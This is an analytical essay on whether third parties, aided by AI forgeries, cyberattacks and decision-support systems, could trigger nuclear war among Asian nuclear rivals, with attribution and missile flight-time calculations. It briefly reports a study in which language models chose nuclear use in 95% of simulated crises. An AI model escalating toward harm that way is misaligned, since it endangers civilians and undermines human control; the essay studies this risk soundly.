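# AI and the Risk That a Third Party Triggers Nuclear War in South and East Asia

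## Nuclear rivalries in Asia and the idea of catalytic escalation

Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party, intentionally or not, causes or deepens a conflict between two other states. If the two states end up fighting, the conflict is called a catalytic war. The third party can be another nuclear-armed state, an ally, a militant group or an artificial intelligence (AI) system acting without any state's order. Strategists developed the idea during the cold war, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Asia now has several pairs of nuclear-armed opponents, which raises the questions of whether a third party could start a nuclear war between any of these pairs and whether AI makes that easier.

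South and East Asia have two main groups of nuclear rivals. China, India and Pakistan share disputed land borders. Further east, the United States, China, North Korea and Russia face one another in disputes that involve Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which has nuclear weapons.

### Arsenals, promises and disputes

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all but Britain, France and Israel have opponents in South or East Asia. Governments disclose little about their warheads, so the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates the numbers from the missiles and aircraft that analysts can observe and from the plutonium and enriched uranium that each state has probably produced. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the institute's latest yearbook, estimates that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the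 United States held some 83 per cent of them. The four Asian arsenals are far smaller, but three of them grew during 2025.

| State | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Main opponents in Asia | Declared policy on first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | United States and its allies | Keeps the option |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | China, North Korea, Russia | Keeps the option |
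| China | 600 | 620 | United States, India | No first use |
| India | 180 | 190 | China, Pakistan | No first use, with an exception for chemical and biological attack |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | India | No pledge |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | United States, South Korea, Japan | Allows first use |

The Russian increase is largely a correction to SIPRI's earlier estimate. North Korea has probably made enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads, 50% more than it has assembled.

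In a white paper of November 2025, China repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It also promises never to use them against states that have none (Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*), a group that includes Japan and South Korea. India set out its own no-first-use policy in 2003 and threatened massive retaliation against anyone who strikes it with nuclear weapons. The one exception is that India may use nuclear weapons in response to a major chemical or biological attack on India, or on Indian forces anywhere. A militant group could carry out such an attack, and India would then have to decide which state, if any, to hold responsible. This is a problem of attribution, the term specialists use for working out who carried out an attack or sent a false signal, and how sure one can be.

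Pakistan has not pledged to refrain from using nuclear weapons first. It relies on nuclear threats to offset India's stronger conventional forces, according to an article in South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington. The United States and Russia keep the option of first use against a broad range of nuclear and non-nuclear threats, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, SIPRI, 2025). North Korea's September 2022 law on its nuclear forces permits a nuclear strike when the leadership judges that an attack is imminent.

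Outsiders cannot verify China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and China's conduct has set off a debate about it. Kristensen and Korda point to quick-launch missiles in new silos and to a possible capability for launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. China could still describe such a launch as retaliation, but if the warning were false, the launch would break the pledge. A third party might try to create such a false warning.

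No first use is a reasonable policy only for a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The state needs weapons that the attacker cannot find or destroy. It also needs working nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors and links through which leaders decide on nuclear use and order it. In India, only a council chaired by the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. In China, the authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body.

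Specialists use the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which nuclear-armed states are confident that no opponent can undermine their deterrent. Topychkanov (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, adopted this definition for a volume of essays on South Asia. Chernavskikh and Palayer define it more narrowly, as a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Both definitions concern what opponents can do to each other, so two states could meet either one and still be vulnerable to deception by an outsider.

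Four territorial disputes could bring these arsenals into play:

- India and Pakistan each hold part of Kashmir and have contested it since 1947.
- China and India disagree about their Himalayan border. Their troops faced each other for 73 days at Doklam in 2017 and fought a deadly clash in the Galwan Valley in 2020.
- China claims Taiwan, which governs itself and buys its weapons mainly from the United States.
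- The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice, and the two Korean states have never signed a peace treaty.

### Why China, India and Pakistan form a triangle

India is at the center of a nuclear triangle with China and Pakistan, in which each state's forces and crises affect the others. China is expanding its arsenal mainly to deter the United States, but the expansion also threatens India, which has responded with longer-range missiles and nuclear-armed submarines. Kristensen and Korda find that over the past decade India has put more of its resources into long-range weapons that appear to be meant for China, although the rivalry with Pakistan still strongly influences its planning. Pakistan cannot count on India using its new forces only against China, so it develops new delivery systems too. The article in South Asian Voices describes this sequence as a strategic chain that runs from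 the United States through China and India to Pakistan.

China is involved in the rivalry between India and Pakistan as Pakistan's main arms supplier. SIPRI reported in March 2026 that 80 per cent of the arms Pakistan imported between 2021 and 2025 came from China, compared with 73 per cent over the five years before that. Pakistan received 61 per cent of China's arms exports, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper that drew on the same data. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, China reportedly also gave Pakistan live data on Indian deployments.

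These ties mean that India and Pakistan cannot settle their nuclear competition between themselves. If India gave up its long-range missiles to reassure Pakistan, it would weaken its deterrent against China.

Topychkanov records that Indian scholars also object to "South Asia" as a frame for nuclear questions because it leaves out much of what threatens India, above all China. The term suits Pakistan, whose nuclear doctrine centres on India, better than it suits India, which has to deter both Pakistan and China. Many authors now write "Southern Asia" when they mean to include China. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013) argued similarly that analysts who looked only at pairs of states missed important causes of the competition, and that China, as the strongest competitor, sat at the top of a triangle. The objection matters for catalytic escalation because a study confined to India and Pakistan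 leaves out any third party.

Scholars disagree about how dangerous the triangle is. *Geopolitical Entanglements and the China India Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma* (2022), a paper from a government think tank in Beijing, maintains that China does not want to be involved in the India–Pakistan confrontation, but concedes that China shapes it to some extent. A guest column in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *China-India Brief #263* (2026) describes a durable arrangement in which all three states show restraint, producing "stability without trust". The arms sales and the reported data-sharing cast some doubt on the claim that China prefers to keep out. They do not show that China wants a war, and its own border dispute with India gives it reasons to avoid one. China is also not the only possible third party. According to the Stimson Center's *The China-India-Pakistan Triangle*, commentators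 worried during a border standoff between China and India about how Pakistan might use the situation.

### Allies as third parties in East Asia

The East Asian triangles differ because some of their members have no nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea rely on extended deterrence, the US promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Unlike them, Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, which leaves open whether it would fight for the island. On the other side, North Korea has defence treaties with China and Russia.

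A non-nuclear ally can draw two nuclear powers into a war. If North Korean artillery killed South Korean soldiers and South Korea retaliated against a command post, North Korea might mistake the strike for the start of a joint campaign with the United States and use its nuclear weapons early, as its law allows. South Korea would then be the third party that drew the United States and North Korea into war, despite having no nuclear weapons and perhaps without wanting the conflict to spread. Taiwan could similarly draw the United States and China into a war.

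An ally with capable forces of its own can more easily act before its protector agrees. Allies and partners in the region are arming quickly. According to SIPRI, Japan's arms imports rose by 76 per cent and Taiwan's by 54 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25.

Outside powers also become involved differently in the two regions. China has no treaty that obliges it to fight for Pakistan, and it exerts influence through weapons, information and pressure on India's northern border. In East Asia, formal commitments tie the nuclear powers to local disputes, and a clash in Korea could involve four nuclear-armed states. Chernavskikh and Palayer observe that such alliances complicate escalation and that conflicts with many participants leave more room for misreading.

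### Catalytic, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Writers on nuclear war usually distinguish three kinds of escalation, which Chernavskikh and Palayer call deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. In May 2025, for example, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. If Pakistan had interpreted the strikes as an attempt to disarm it and responded with nuclear weapons, the escalation would have been inadvertent. Accidental escalation results from a mistake or an unauthorised act, such as when a warning satellite malfunctions and reports a launch that never happened.

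Catalytic escalation differs from these because it requires a third party. For example, a militant group could release a forged satellite picture of Pakistani missile launchers leaving their garrison. Suppose India believed it and readied its own missiles, and Pakistan saw the preparations and did the same. The group would have caused the crisis, even though both governments acted deliberately and no equipment failed.

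The usual list of escalation types has no catalytic category because it sorts escalation by the escalating state's intent, whereas "catalytic" refers to who set events in motion. The same event can therefore be catalytic and also fit a category on the list. If a hacker makes a warning system report a nonexistent missile, the operators will at first see an accident or an attack, and they will discover that a third party was involved only if they can trace the hack to its source.

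The definition also covers both open support and deception, which are quite different. A state that openly arms one side or shares intelligence with it may deepen a conflict, whereas a forger or hacker who poses as one of the opponents may cause one. Open support is common and leaves records, as China's arms sales do. Successful deception leaves the victims blaming each other, so a shortage of known cases is weak evidence that it does not happen. Proof of open support is also weak evidence of how likely deception is.

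### The military uses of AI that matter

Public discussion tends to start from the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, governments have found this idea relatively easy to disavow but have not formally renounced it. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems. They assume that it is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, but secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming this. Most of the ways AI could help a third party trigger a nuclear war do not depend on its use in NC3 systems.

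Every later decision depends on sensing and warning. Analysts use AI to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers and to detect submarines in ocean noise. Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University argued in 2018, in a study that Saalman summarises, that better reconnaissance could calm a crisis by giving distrustful leaders more credible information. They also feared that it could expose the mobile launchers that China and Russia depend on for a second strike, and so increase the pressure to fire early. A third party with good sensors can also pass what it finds to one side.

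Decision-support systems combine data from many sources and may recommend a course of action. They save time, but users often cannot see how a system arrives at a recommendation, and people under pressure tend to trust it. An outsider who corrupts the incoming data could influence the recommendation without having access to any weapons.

Autonomous weapons can also make attacks harder to attribute, because a drone or an uncrewed submarine has no crew whose capture would reveal who sent it. If such craft can find and attack nuclear forces, their presence alone may make a state doubt its ability to retaliate.

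Cyber operations are a more obvious route to catalytic escalation. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe a scenario in which a state uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The attacker in their example is the victim's opponent, but the escalation would be catalytic if a third party carried out the attack and the victim blamed its usual rival.

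Fabricating media takes the fewest resources of these methods and, unlike most weapons programmes, does not require those of a state. Maaike Verbruggen, a contributor to Topychkanov's volume, warned in 2020 that AI could produce convincing satellite images of missile launchers under construction or on the move. Networks of automated accounts could then spread the images until the public demanded retaliation.

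That volume did not accept that AI could cause a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or between India and China, in the foreseeable future, on the grounds that neither India nor Pakistan had many military applications of AI at the time. That reason has weakened, at least for India. Saalman's survey of official, technical and press reports finds signs of AI in the production of India's nuclear-capable missiles and in a range of its drones, and finds AI in China's radars, early-warning platforms and uncrewed submarines. India's official statements still present military AI chiefly as a means of guarding its borders and fighting terrorism, but its crises with China and Pakistan also tend to begin at the borders or with terrorist attacks.

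## The theory of catalytic war, from the 1960s to AI

The idea of catalytic war dates from the late 1950s, when few states had nuclear weapons and American strategists expected more to follow, a prospect they called the "Nth country problem". One of their fears was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The term "catalytic" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and is itself unchanged, just as the small power would escape the war it had caused.

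### The cold war argument

In *A theory of catalytic war*, Kobe (1962) based the idea on mistaken attribution. The third party attacks one nuclear power, and the victim blames its rival and retaliates. The rival knows it did nothing, so it treats the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and responds in kind. Deterrence makes this possible because it requires a nuclear power to convince others that it will retaliate, and a third party can exploit that commitment.

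*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) traces the Cold War debate before revising the theory. Several writers, including Arthur Burns in a 1959 monograph, thought a minor power might gain if the superpowers devastated each other, because it would suffer relatively little damage and could dictate how the conflict ended. In 1960, Fred Iklé considered a version that needed no real attack. A false alert might persuade one or both opponents that an attack was imminent and that striking first was the best or only choice.

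Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used the term more broadly, to also cover cases in which a third party enlarged an existing conflict. He considered desperate countries as well as ambitious ones. In one of his examples, India is losing a war against China and might try by any available means to bring about an American attack on China.

Most strategists thought such a plot would fail. Kissinger and others argued that the resulting war might destroy the instigator too. Iklé added that even a successful plotter would remain in danger, since discovery would almost guarantee an attack on its leadership. A single explosion of unknown origin would also look little like a superpower's first strike, which would involve hundreds of warheads aimed at the other side's forces. A government with a secure second-strike capability could take time to investigate before it responded. According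 to Johnson, better early warning, better communication channels and tacit cooperation between the superpowers reduced the remaining risk.

In the Hudson Institute's *some problems in the near future*, Kahn also considered how other nations would react if a reckless leader disarmed a neighbour in a surprise attack. He thought they would be indignant but unlikely to start a nuclear war to avenge an attack that had already succeeded.

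The Cold War discussion was largely speculative. Schelling (1960) remarked in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might begin.

Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, returned to the subject in 1985 with a chapter in *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a Harvard study of how a nuclear war might start. According to The New York Review of Books, the book's editors believed that preventing nuclear war depended on preventing any war that might draw in NATO and the Warsaw Pact. On that view, an ally or client that pulls its protector into a local war is more dangerous than a hidden plotter.

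### Catalytic postures and outside brokers

Vipin Narang, a political scientist, gave the word "catalytic" a different meaning in his book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). For him, a weak nuclear state has a catalytic posture if it tries to make a stronger patron intervene on its behalf by threatening to escalate. The threat is often ambiguous, such as a hint that the state will assemble, test or use a weapon unless help arrives. Narang assigned this posture to Israel until the early 1990s, to South Africa in the 1980s and to Pakistan from the mid-1980s until its nuclear tests of 1998. Pakistan wanted the United States to intervene.

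A catalytic posture is very different from a catalytic war. The state making the threat is one of the two opponents, wants its patron to know who is responsible, and usually hopes the patron will stop the fighting. Pakistan's past use of such a posture is therefore not evidence that anyone has tried to trick India and Pakistan into a war.

The posture can still cause a war by mistake. India can also see the preparations that Pakistan makes for American satellites to see, and may conclude that Pakistan is about to strike. If AI helps more governments find such preparations quickly, the patron will receive the signal more reliably, but the opponent will also see it sooner. Convincing forgeries would make the signal less reliable, because the patron might dismiss a genuine warning as fake.

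Moeed Yusuf, a Pakistani scholar who later became his country's national security adviser, studied what happens when both opponents want an outsider's help. His book *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018) covers the Kargil conflict of 1999, the military standoff of 2001–02 and the crisis after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. He calls the pattern "brokered bargaining". India and Pakistan each raised the apparent risk of war so that the United States would put pressure on the other, but held back enough to keep American goodwill. The United States wanted above all to prevent a nuclear war, so it pressed both countries for restraint.

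In Yusuf's account, the third party restrains nuclear rivals, which complicates the claim that outsiders endanger them. But a government that escalates to get the broker's attention may frighten its opponent more than it intends, and both rivals may take greater risks because they expect the broker to step in. They also depend on the broker's information. Someone who wanted to provoke a war could send forged evidence to Washington instead of Delhi or Islamabad, and the United States might then pass on the false warning with its own authority.

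### Johnson's revision

Johnson returned to Kobe's original sense of the term. The Cold War objections assumed that the instigator was a state with much to lose. In most of Johnson's scenarios, the instigator is instead a non-state group or a hired proxy, and it uses manipulated information or a non-nuclear attack rather than a nuclear explosion. The instigator creates a false signal, one state misreads it and retaliates against another, and that state strikes back. Johnson expects AI to make each step easier.

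A government that provoked a nuclear war would risk its own destruction, but a terrorist group with an apocalyptic outlook might accept or even welcome that risk. In the past such a group needed a nuclear device, and experts rate its chances of stealing or building one as extremely low. Interfering with information takes fewer resources, but an attack on a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network still requires reconnaissance, rehearsal and detailed knowledge of the target's procedures. In 2021, Johnson considered all of this beyond less sophisticated groups. He expected AI to make such attacks easier, mainly by helping outsiders distort what decision-makers see. His book *AI and the Bomb* extends the argument to states without nuclear weapons, which could exploit the arsenals of others, according to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book in Arms Control Today.

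Johnson's four scenarios show the forms that the false signal or deniable attack could take:

- A group carries out a cyber operation against two rival states, and each concludes that the other is responsible.
- Someone floods social media and open mapping platforms with fake satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move.
- Insurgents backed by one state send a swarm of small autonomous drones over its rival's territory to gather intelligence.
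- Hired hackers plant a fabricated video, in which a state's commanders plan a first strike, in the intelligence systems of its rival.

Johnson calls the first of these a "double-sided" attack, which is harder to expose because each government has apparent evidence against the other. AI makes the deception more realistic and increases its volume. Johnson reported in 2021 that experts expected amateurs to be able to produce photorealistic forgeries at low cost. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that deepfakes have since misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to and spread AI-generated images.

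The target must then misread what it sees. Johnson draws on psychological research showing that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe. In a crisis, an ordinary troop movement can look like preparation for war. More data may not help, since it gives officials more chances to see a pattern that is not there. The US Navy has reported that its sensors produce more data than it can handle. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, also makes a misreading more likely.

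Misreading leads to retaliation if leaders feel they cannot wait. The public may demand a quick response, and a state that fears losing its missiles may prefer to use them while it can. A cyberattack on systems that conventional and nuclear forces share adds to this pressure. Johnson expects AI to speed up operations and leave less time for checking. He also thinks states with vulnerable forces, such as North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps China, have more reason to automate parts of their response.

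Counter-retaliation requires the least deception, because by this stage the wrongly accused state has really been attacked. The attack looks unprovoked to that state, which may fear that the next strike will kill its leaders. The state can deny the original act, but its opponent has little reason to believe a denial in the middle of a crisis. When evidence is easy to forge, the opponent may also reject genuine proof of innocence.

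These scenarios are limited as evidence. Johnson assumes in all of them that the two states are already in a crisis, so the third party worsens a conflict more than it creates one. In the drone scenario, the victim is partly right to suspect its rival, which does sponsor the insurgents. Johnson also says little about the motives of non-state groups, although the first step depends on someone who wants to provoke a war or is careless about causing one. He presents the scenarios as fiction and recommends war games to test how people would behave.

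His later work relies less on an outside instigator. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) describes a fictional crisis in which a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel, AI systems on both sides misinterpret the responses, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) also uses fictional Taiwan crises to argue that states cannot rely on a nuclear stalemate to contain smaller conflicts. Such escalation is inadvertent or accidental unless an outsider sets it off. It may well be the more likely danger, but it does not support the claim about third parties.

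### How a leader should weigh evidence that AI can forge

A hypothetical example shows how easy forgery can affect attribution. Suppose someone has sabotaged a military satellite, and the victim's leader is 60% sure that the country's main rival did it. The only other possibility is a third party. Investigators then find a technical signature, such as code that the rival's hackers are known to use. They estimate a 90% chance of finding it if the rival was responsible, and a 30% chance if a third party was, because the third party would have had to forge it successfully.

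Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, multiplies the original odds by the ratio of these two chances. The odds that the rival did it start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The signature is three times as likely if the rival is guilty, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

If AI raises the chance of a successful forgery to 80%, the signature is only 1.125 times as likely with a guilty rival as with an innocent one, and the leader's belief should rise to just 63%. Finding no signature also becomes less informative, as the last row shows.

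| What the investigators find | Belief in the rival's guilt if forgery is hard | Belief in the rival's guilt if forgery is easy |
|---|---|---|
| No result yet | 60% | 60% |
| The signature | 82% | 63% |
| No signature | 18% | 43% |

False evidence is therefore less convincing when forgery is easy. A leader who would retaliate only when at least 75% sure would act on the signature alone if forgery were hard, but not if it were easy. A third party that relied on a forged signature would fail to provoke a leader who knew how easy forgery had become.

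A guilty rival benefits from the same doubt, because it can attack, leave its usual traces and claim that somebody forged them. The leader will then have no good reason to be more than 63% sure of its guilt. This could encourage attacks by states that would otherwise expect the victim to identify them. An innocent rival is worse off, because an investigation that finds no evidence against it lowers suspicion only to 43% instead of 18%.

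The third party does best when forgery has become easy but the leader has not noticed. Such a leader would still treat the signature as strong evidence and be 82% confident when only 63% was justified. The third party would then push the leader past the 75% threshold in 80% of its attempts, up from 30% before AI. Governments could reduce this danger by regularly testing how well their own specialists can forge the kinds of evidence their leaders rely on.

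Other kinds of evidence can restore confidence. Suppose the leader also has independent evidence, such as an intercepted order, that is 90% likely to turn up if the rival is guilty and 10% likely if the rival is innocent. Even if forgery is easy, the leader's belief that the rival is guilty would rise from 63% to about 94%. This works only if the forger cannot fake both pieces of evidence. The example also assumes a leader who calculates calmly, but Johnson cites research showing that people judge probabilities poorly and tend to treat unlikely events as impossible.

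### Why the sequence might fail

Every step of the plot has to succeed before somebody corrects the error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false signal has a 50% chance of reaching the right officials in convincing form, and that misreading, retaliation and counter-retaliation each have a 50% chance once the previous step has succeeded. The plot would then have about a 6% chance of causing a war. Perfect forgery would only double that to about 12%, because it would not change the odds of the later human decisions. AI could have a larger effect by increasing the number of attempts. With ten independent attempts at 6% each, the chance that at least one would succeed is nearly half. Real attempts would not be independent, however, because exposing one forgery would put officials on guard against the next.

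Johnson's shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point considers how the fake satellite images might fail. Detection software might identify them as false, or the accused government might reassure its opponent through diplomats or a private channel. Johnson replies that a forgery is extremely hard to contain once it has spread widely, and that people may accept a fake that experts can easily expose. This reply applies better to public opinion than to nuclear decisions, because governments have their own satellites and radars, and a forgery that fooled the public would not necessarily fool them.

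The instigator would still face considerable risks. A militant group based in Pakistan would probably lose its members, its supporters and its refuge in a nuclear war with India. Only a group indifferent to all of these would want such a war, so Johnson's argument about apocalyptic beliefs applies to few groups. A more convincing reply is that the instigator may want only a border clash, a broken peace process or a propaganda victory, and then lose control of events. The danger of retaliation and fallout would not deter such an instigator, because it would not expect a nuclear war.

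Leaders and officers have often waited when warnings looked real. In November 1979 a training program caused American computers to display a large Soviet attack, and officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. In both cases the officers faced the same choice as the target of a successful deception, although no third party was involved. South Asian governments have also received false reports without going to war.

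This record is only partly reassuring. People can study these cases because the warnings did not end in nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union also had large arsenals that could survive an attack, while some Asian states are less sure that theirs would and may have less time to respond. The Modern War Institute article recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took a false report of an imminent Soviet attack seriously despite its extensive warning system.

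Accurate information does not guarantee restraint either. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran. The United States could win that war, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner and prevent further American military deaths. About 32% supported the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 28% when it would kill 2 million. When the participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5%, but the share who chose either strike rose to 40%.

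The participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the outcome, so the figures cannot predict what a head of government would do. But the experiment shows that the options people are offered change their willingness to use nuclear weapons, even when the facts stay the same. A decision-support system that added a supposedly moderate nuclear option to a list could therefore make retaliation more attractive, whether or not an outsider had interfered with the system.

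### Will AI enter launch decisions?

Some sceptics think the discussion exaggerates AI's role because no government will let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The commentary in AI Frontiers makes this case in response to a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It argues that opponents could manipulate an AI system's inputs and that there are no nuclear wars to train one on. A US law calls for human control of nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

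The same commentary argues that politics is a stronger barrier than technology. Leaders who want power for themselves will not give up their most important decision, especially in an authoritarian state. A study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about China's priorities, although a government would be unlikely to publish requests for its most secret nuclear projects.

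Johnson interprets the incentives differently, arguing that an authoritarian ruler who fears a coup or a strike on the leadership might favour automation because it reduces the number of officers involved in a launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automating launch decisions could also make nuclear threats more credible. An opponent might doubt that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat, but would have less reason to doubt that a machine programmed to do so would. These arguments explain why a state might automate, but they do not show that any Asian state has done so for these reasons.

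Most of the catalytic argument holds even if the sceptics are right about launch decisions. Kobe's theory did not involve computers, and all of Johnson's scenarios could end with a human order. AI Frontiers itself warns that AI makes war more likely through arms racing, deception and faster weapons. In Slovic and Lin's example, an AI system correctly detects moving missile launchers, and an anxious official suspects preparations for an attack. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) blames AI for the 2026 scare between the United States and China, which also did not require a machine with launch authority.

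Automation would matter most at the fourth step, retaliation. If a state let a machine respond to warning data, a third party would need to fool only its sensors and software, and no officer like Petrov could stop the retaliation. People in charge could still catch the error if they had time to look for other evidence and were willing to doubt what their systems reported.

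## Missile flight times and the time leaders have to decide

Officials who receive a warning of a missile attack have at most the missile's flight time to check it. In much of Asia, that is less than 15 minutes.

### How long a ballistic missile takes

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minute or two and then coasts to its target like a thrown stone. The coasting time is easy to estimate if one ignores the Earth's curvature, air resistance and the powered phase.

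For a given speed v, a missile travels farthest if it climbs at 45 degrees, and its upward and forward speeds are then both v/√2. Gravity (g, about 9.8 metres per second squared) takes v/(√2g) seconds to stop the climb. The fall takes equally long, so the flight lasts T = √2v/g. In that time the missile covers a distance of R = (v/√2) × T = v²/g. It therefore needs a speed of √(gR), and substituting this for v gives the flight time from the distance alone:

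T = √(2R/g)

| Distance | South Asian example | East Asian example | Coasting time | Total, with launch and re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | Islamabad to Jammu | Pyongyang to Seoul | 3.4 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| 600 km | Sargodha air base to New Delhi | Pyongyang to Jeju Island | 5.8 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| 2,000 km | Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram | Beijing to Tokyo | 10.6 minutes | About 13 minutes |

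The last column adds a minute for powered flight and a minute for re-entry into the atmosphere, as Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) did in *Early Warning in South Asia*. This probably makes the shortest flight times too long, because a short-range missile covers much of the distance under power.

The three physicists calculated that a missile would coast for 347 seconds between Sargodha, in Pakistan, and New Delhi, three seconds more than the formula gives for the exact distance of 581 km. The Earth's curvature matters more at 2,000 km, where their full calculation gave 701 seconds, roughly 10% more than the formula.

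Flight time grows with the square root of distance, so cutting the distance shortens the flight by a smaller proportion. Sargodha is about 7% as far from New Delhi as American missiles are from Russian targets, but the flight takes about a quarter of the half-hour an intercontinental missile needs. A missile would coast for 8.6 minutes from Pyongyang to Tokyo (about 1,300 km) and for 9.2 minutes from Kunming in China to Kolkata in India (about 1,500 km).

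Other published figures are mostly consistent with these. NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation, estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would take about seven minutes to reach New Delhi and an Indian Pralay less than six to reach Islamabad. CISS, a think tank in Islamabad, puts the flight time between the two countries at under three minutes. By the formula, a missile coasts only about 160 km in three minutes, which is enough to reach targets near the border but not New Delhi, which is more than 300 km from Pakistan.

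An attacker can shorten a missile's flight time by using a lower, flatter path, called a depressed trajectory. Mian and colleagues simulated a missile with roughly the range of Pakistan's Ghauri. On its longest path, it flew 1,082 km in 556 seconds and climbed to 250 km. On a depressed trajectory, it flew 611 km in 312 seconds and stayed below 54 km. The depressed trajectory would save nearly three minutes on a 600 km flight but reduce the missile's maximum range by almost half.

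### What has to happen in those minutes

To launch on warning, a state has to detect the missile, judge whether the warning is real, bring its leaders together and send an order to its forces. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, reconstructed the US procedure from interviews with people who had worked in the warning system. The table compares his timings, as Mian and colleagues summarise them, with a five-minute missile flight from Pakistan to New Delhi.

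| Step | US procedure, 30-minute flight | The same step in a five-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Satellite data reach commanders in about 45 seconds | Radar confirms the missile's course after about 110 seconds |
| Assessment | 3 minutes | Ends about 10 seconds before impact |
| Leaders' conference | About 10 minutes | No time |
| Order and launch | About 5 minutes | No time |

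Detection takes longer in South Asia because radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. Mian and colleagues assumed an Israeli-made Green Pine radar, a type that India had bought, at Ambala air base. A missile launched from Sargodha, 437 km away, would come into view after 87 seconds, and the radar would need about 20 more seconds to establish that it was heading for India. Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust once the missile is above the clouds, but at this distance they would add only 30 to 60 seconds of warning, compared with several minutes between the United States and the Soviet Union.

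Even on the slower eight-minute path, leaders would have only about three minutes left after assessment, less than it takes to order and launch a response. Mian and colleagues concluded that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic".

That would be dangerous because false alarms are common. From 1977 to 1984, American warning systems reported an average of 2,598 possible missile attacks a year, and about 5% of these needed further analysis. According to Scientific American, a flock of geese or turbulent air can cause false alarms on radar, and reflected sunlight can cause them on satellites. In 1980 American officers needed eight minutes to establish that one warning was false. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert that reached President Yeltsin.

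Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a radar ignore weaker signals, but the radar will then miss more real missiles. Commanders must also choose between avoiding false alarms and warning people early. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a partly declassified American document and found that regional missile warning, which also serves US allies, accepts some possible false warnings to alert people sooner. This is sensible when the warning sends people to shelters, but much less so when it could lead to a launch.

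### How much time AI could save

AI could not eliminate the detection delay of the first minute or so, because the horizon and clouds would still hide a missile from sensors just after launch. It could speed up tracking and assessment by comparing radar and satellite data within seconds. It might also shorten the conference by preparing information and options for leaders, although they would still need time to think.

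As a rough calculation, if detection takes 87 seconds, tracking and assessment 200 seconds, and order and launch 5 minutes, and leaders confer for the 3 minutes that Russian procedures allow, the whole sequence takes 12.8 minutes. If AI cut tracking and assessment to 20 seconds, it would take 9.8 minutes. If the leaders' conference were also removed, it would take 6.8 minutes.

A missile takes eight minutes to fly 600 km on its most energy-efficient path, so India or Pakistan could launch before impact only if leaders took no part in the decision. On a depressed trajectory, which is lower and quicker, even full automation would be too slow. A 1,300 km flight takes about 10.6 minutes, and AI could save enough time for a human decision that would otherwise be impossible. These estimates assume launch procedures take as long as they do in the American and Russian systems, but procedures in Asia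 may be faster or slower.

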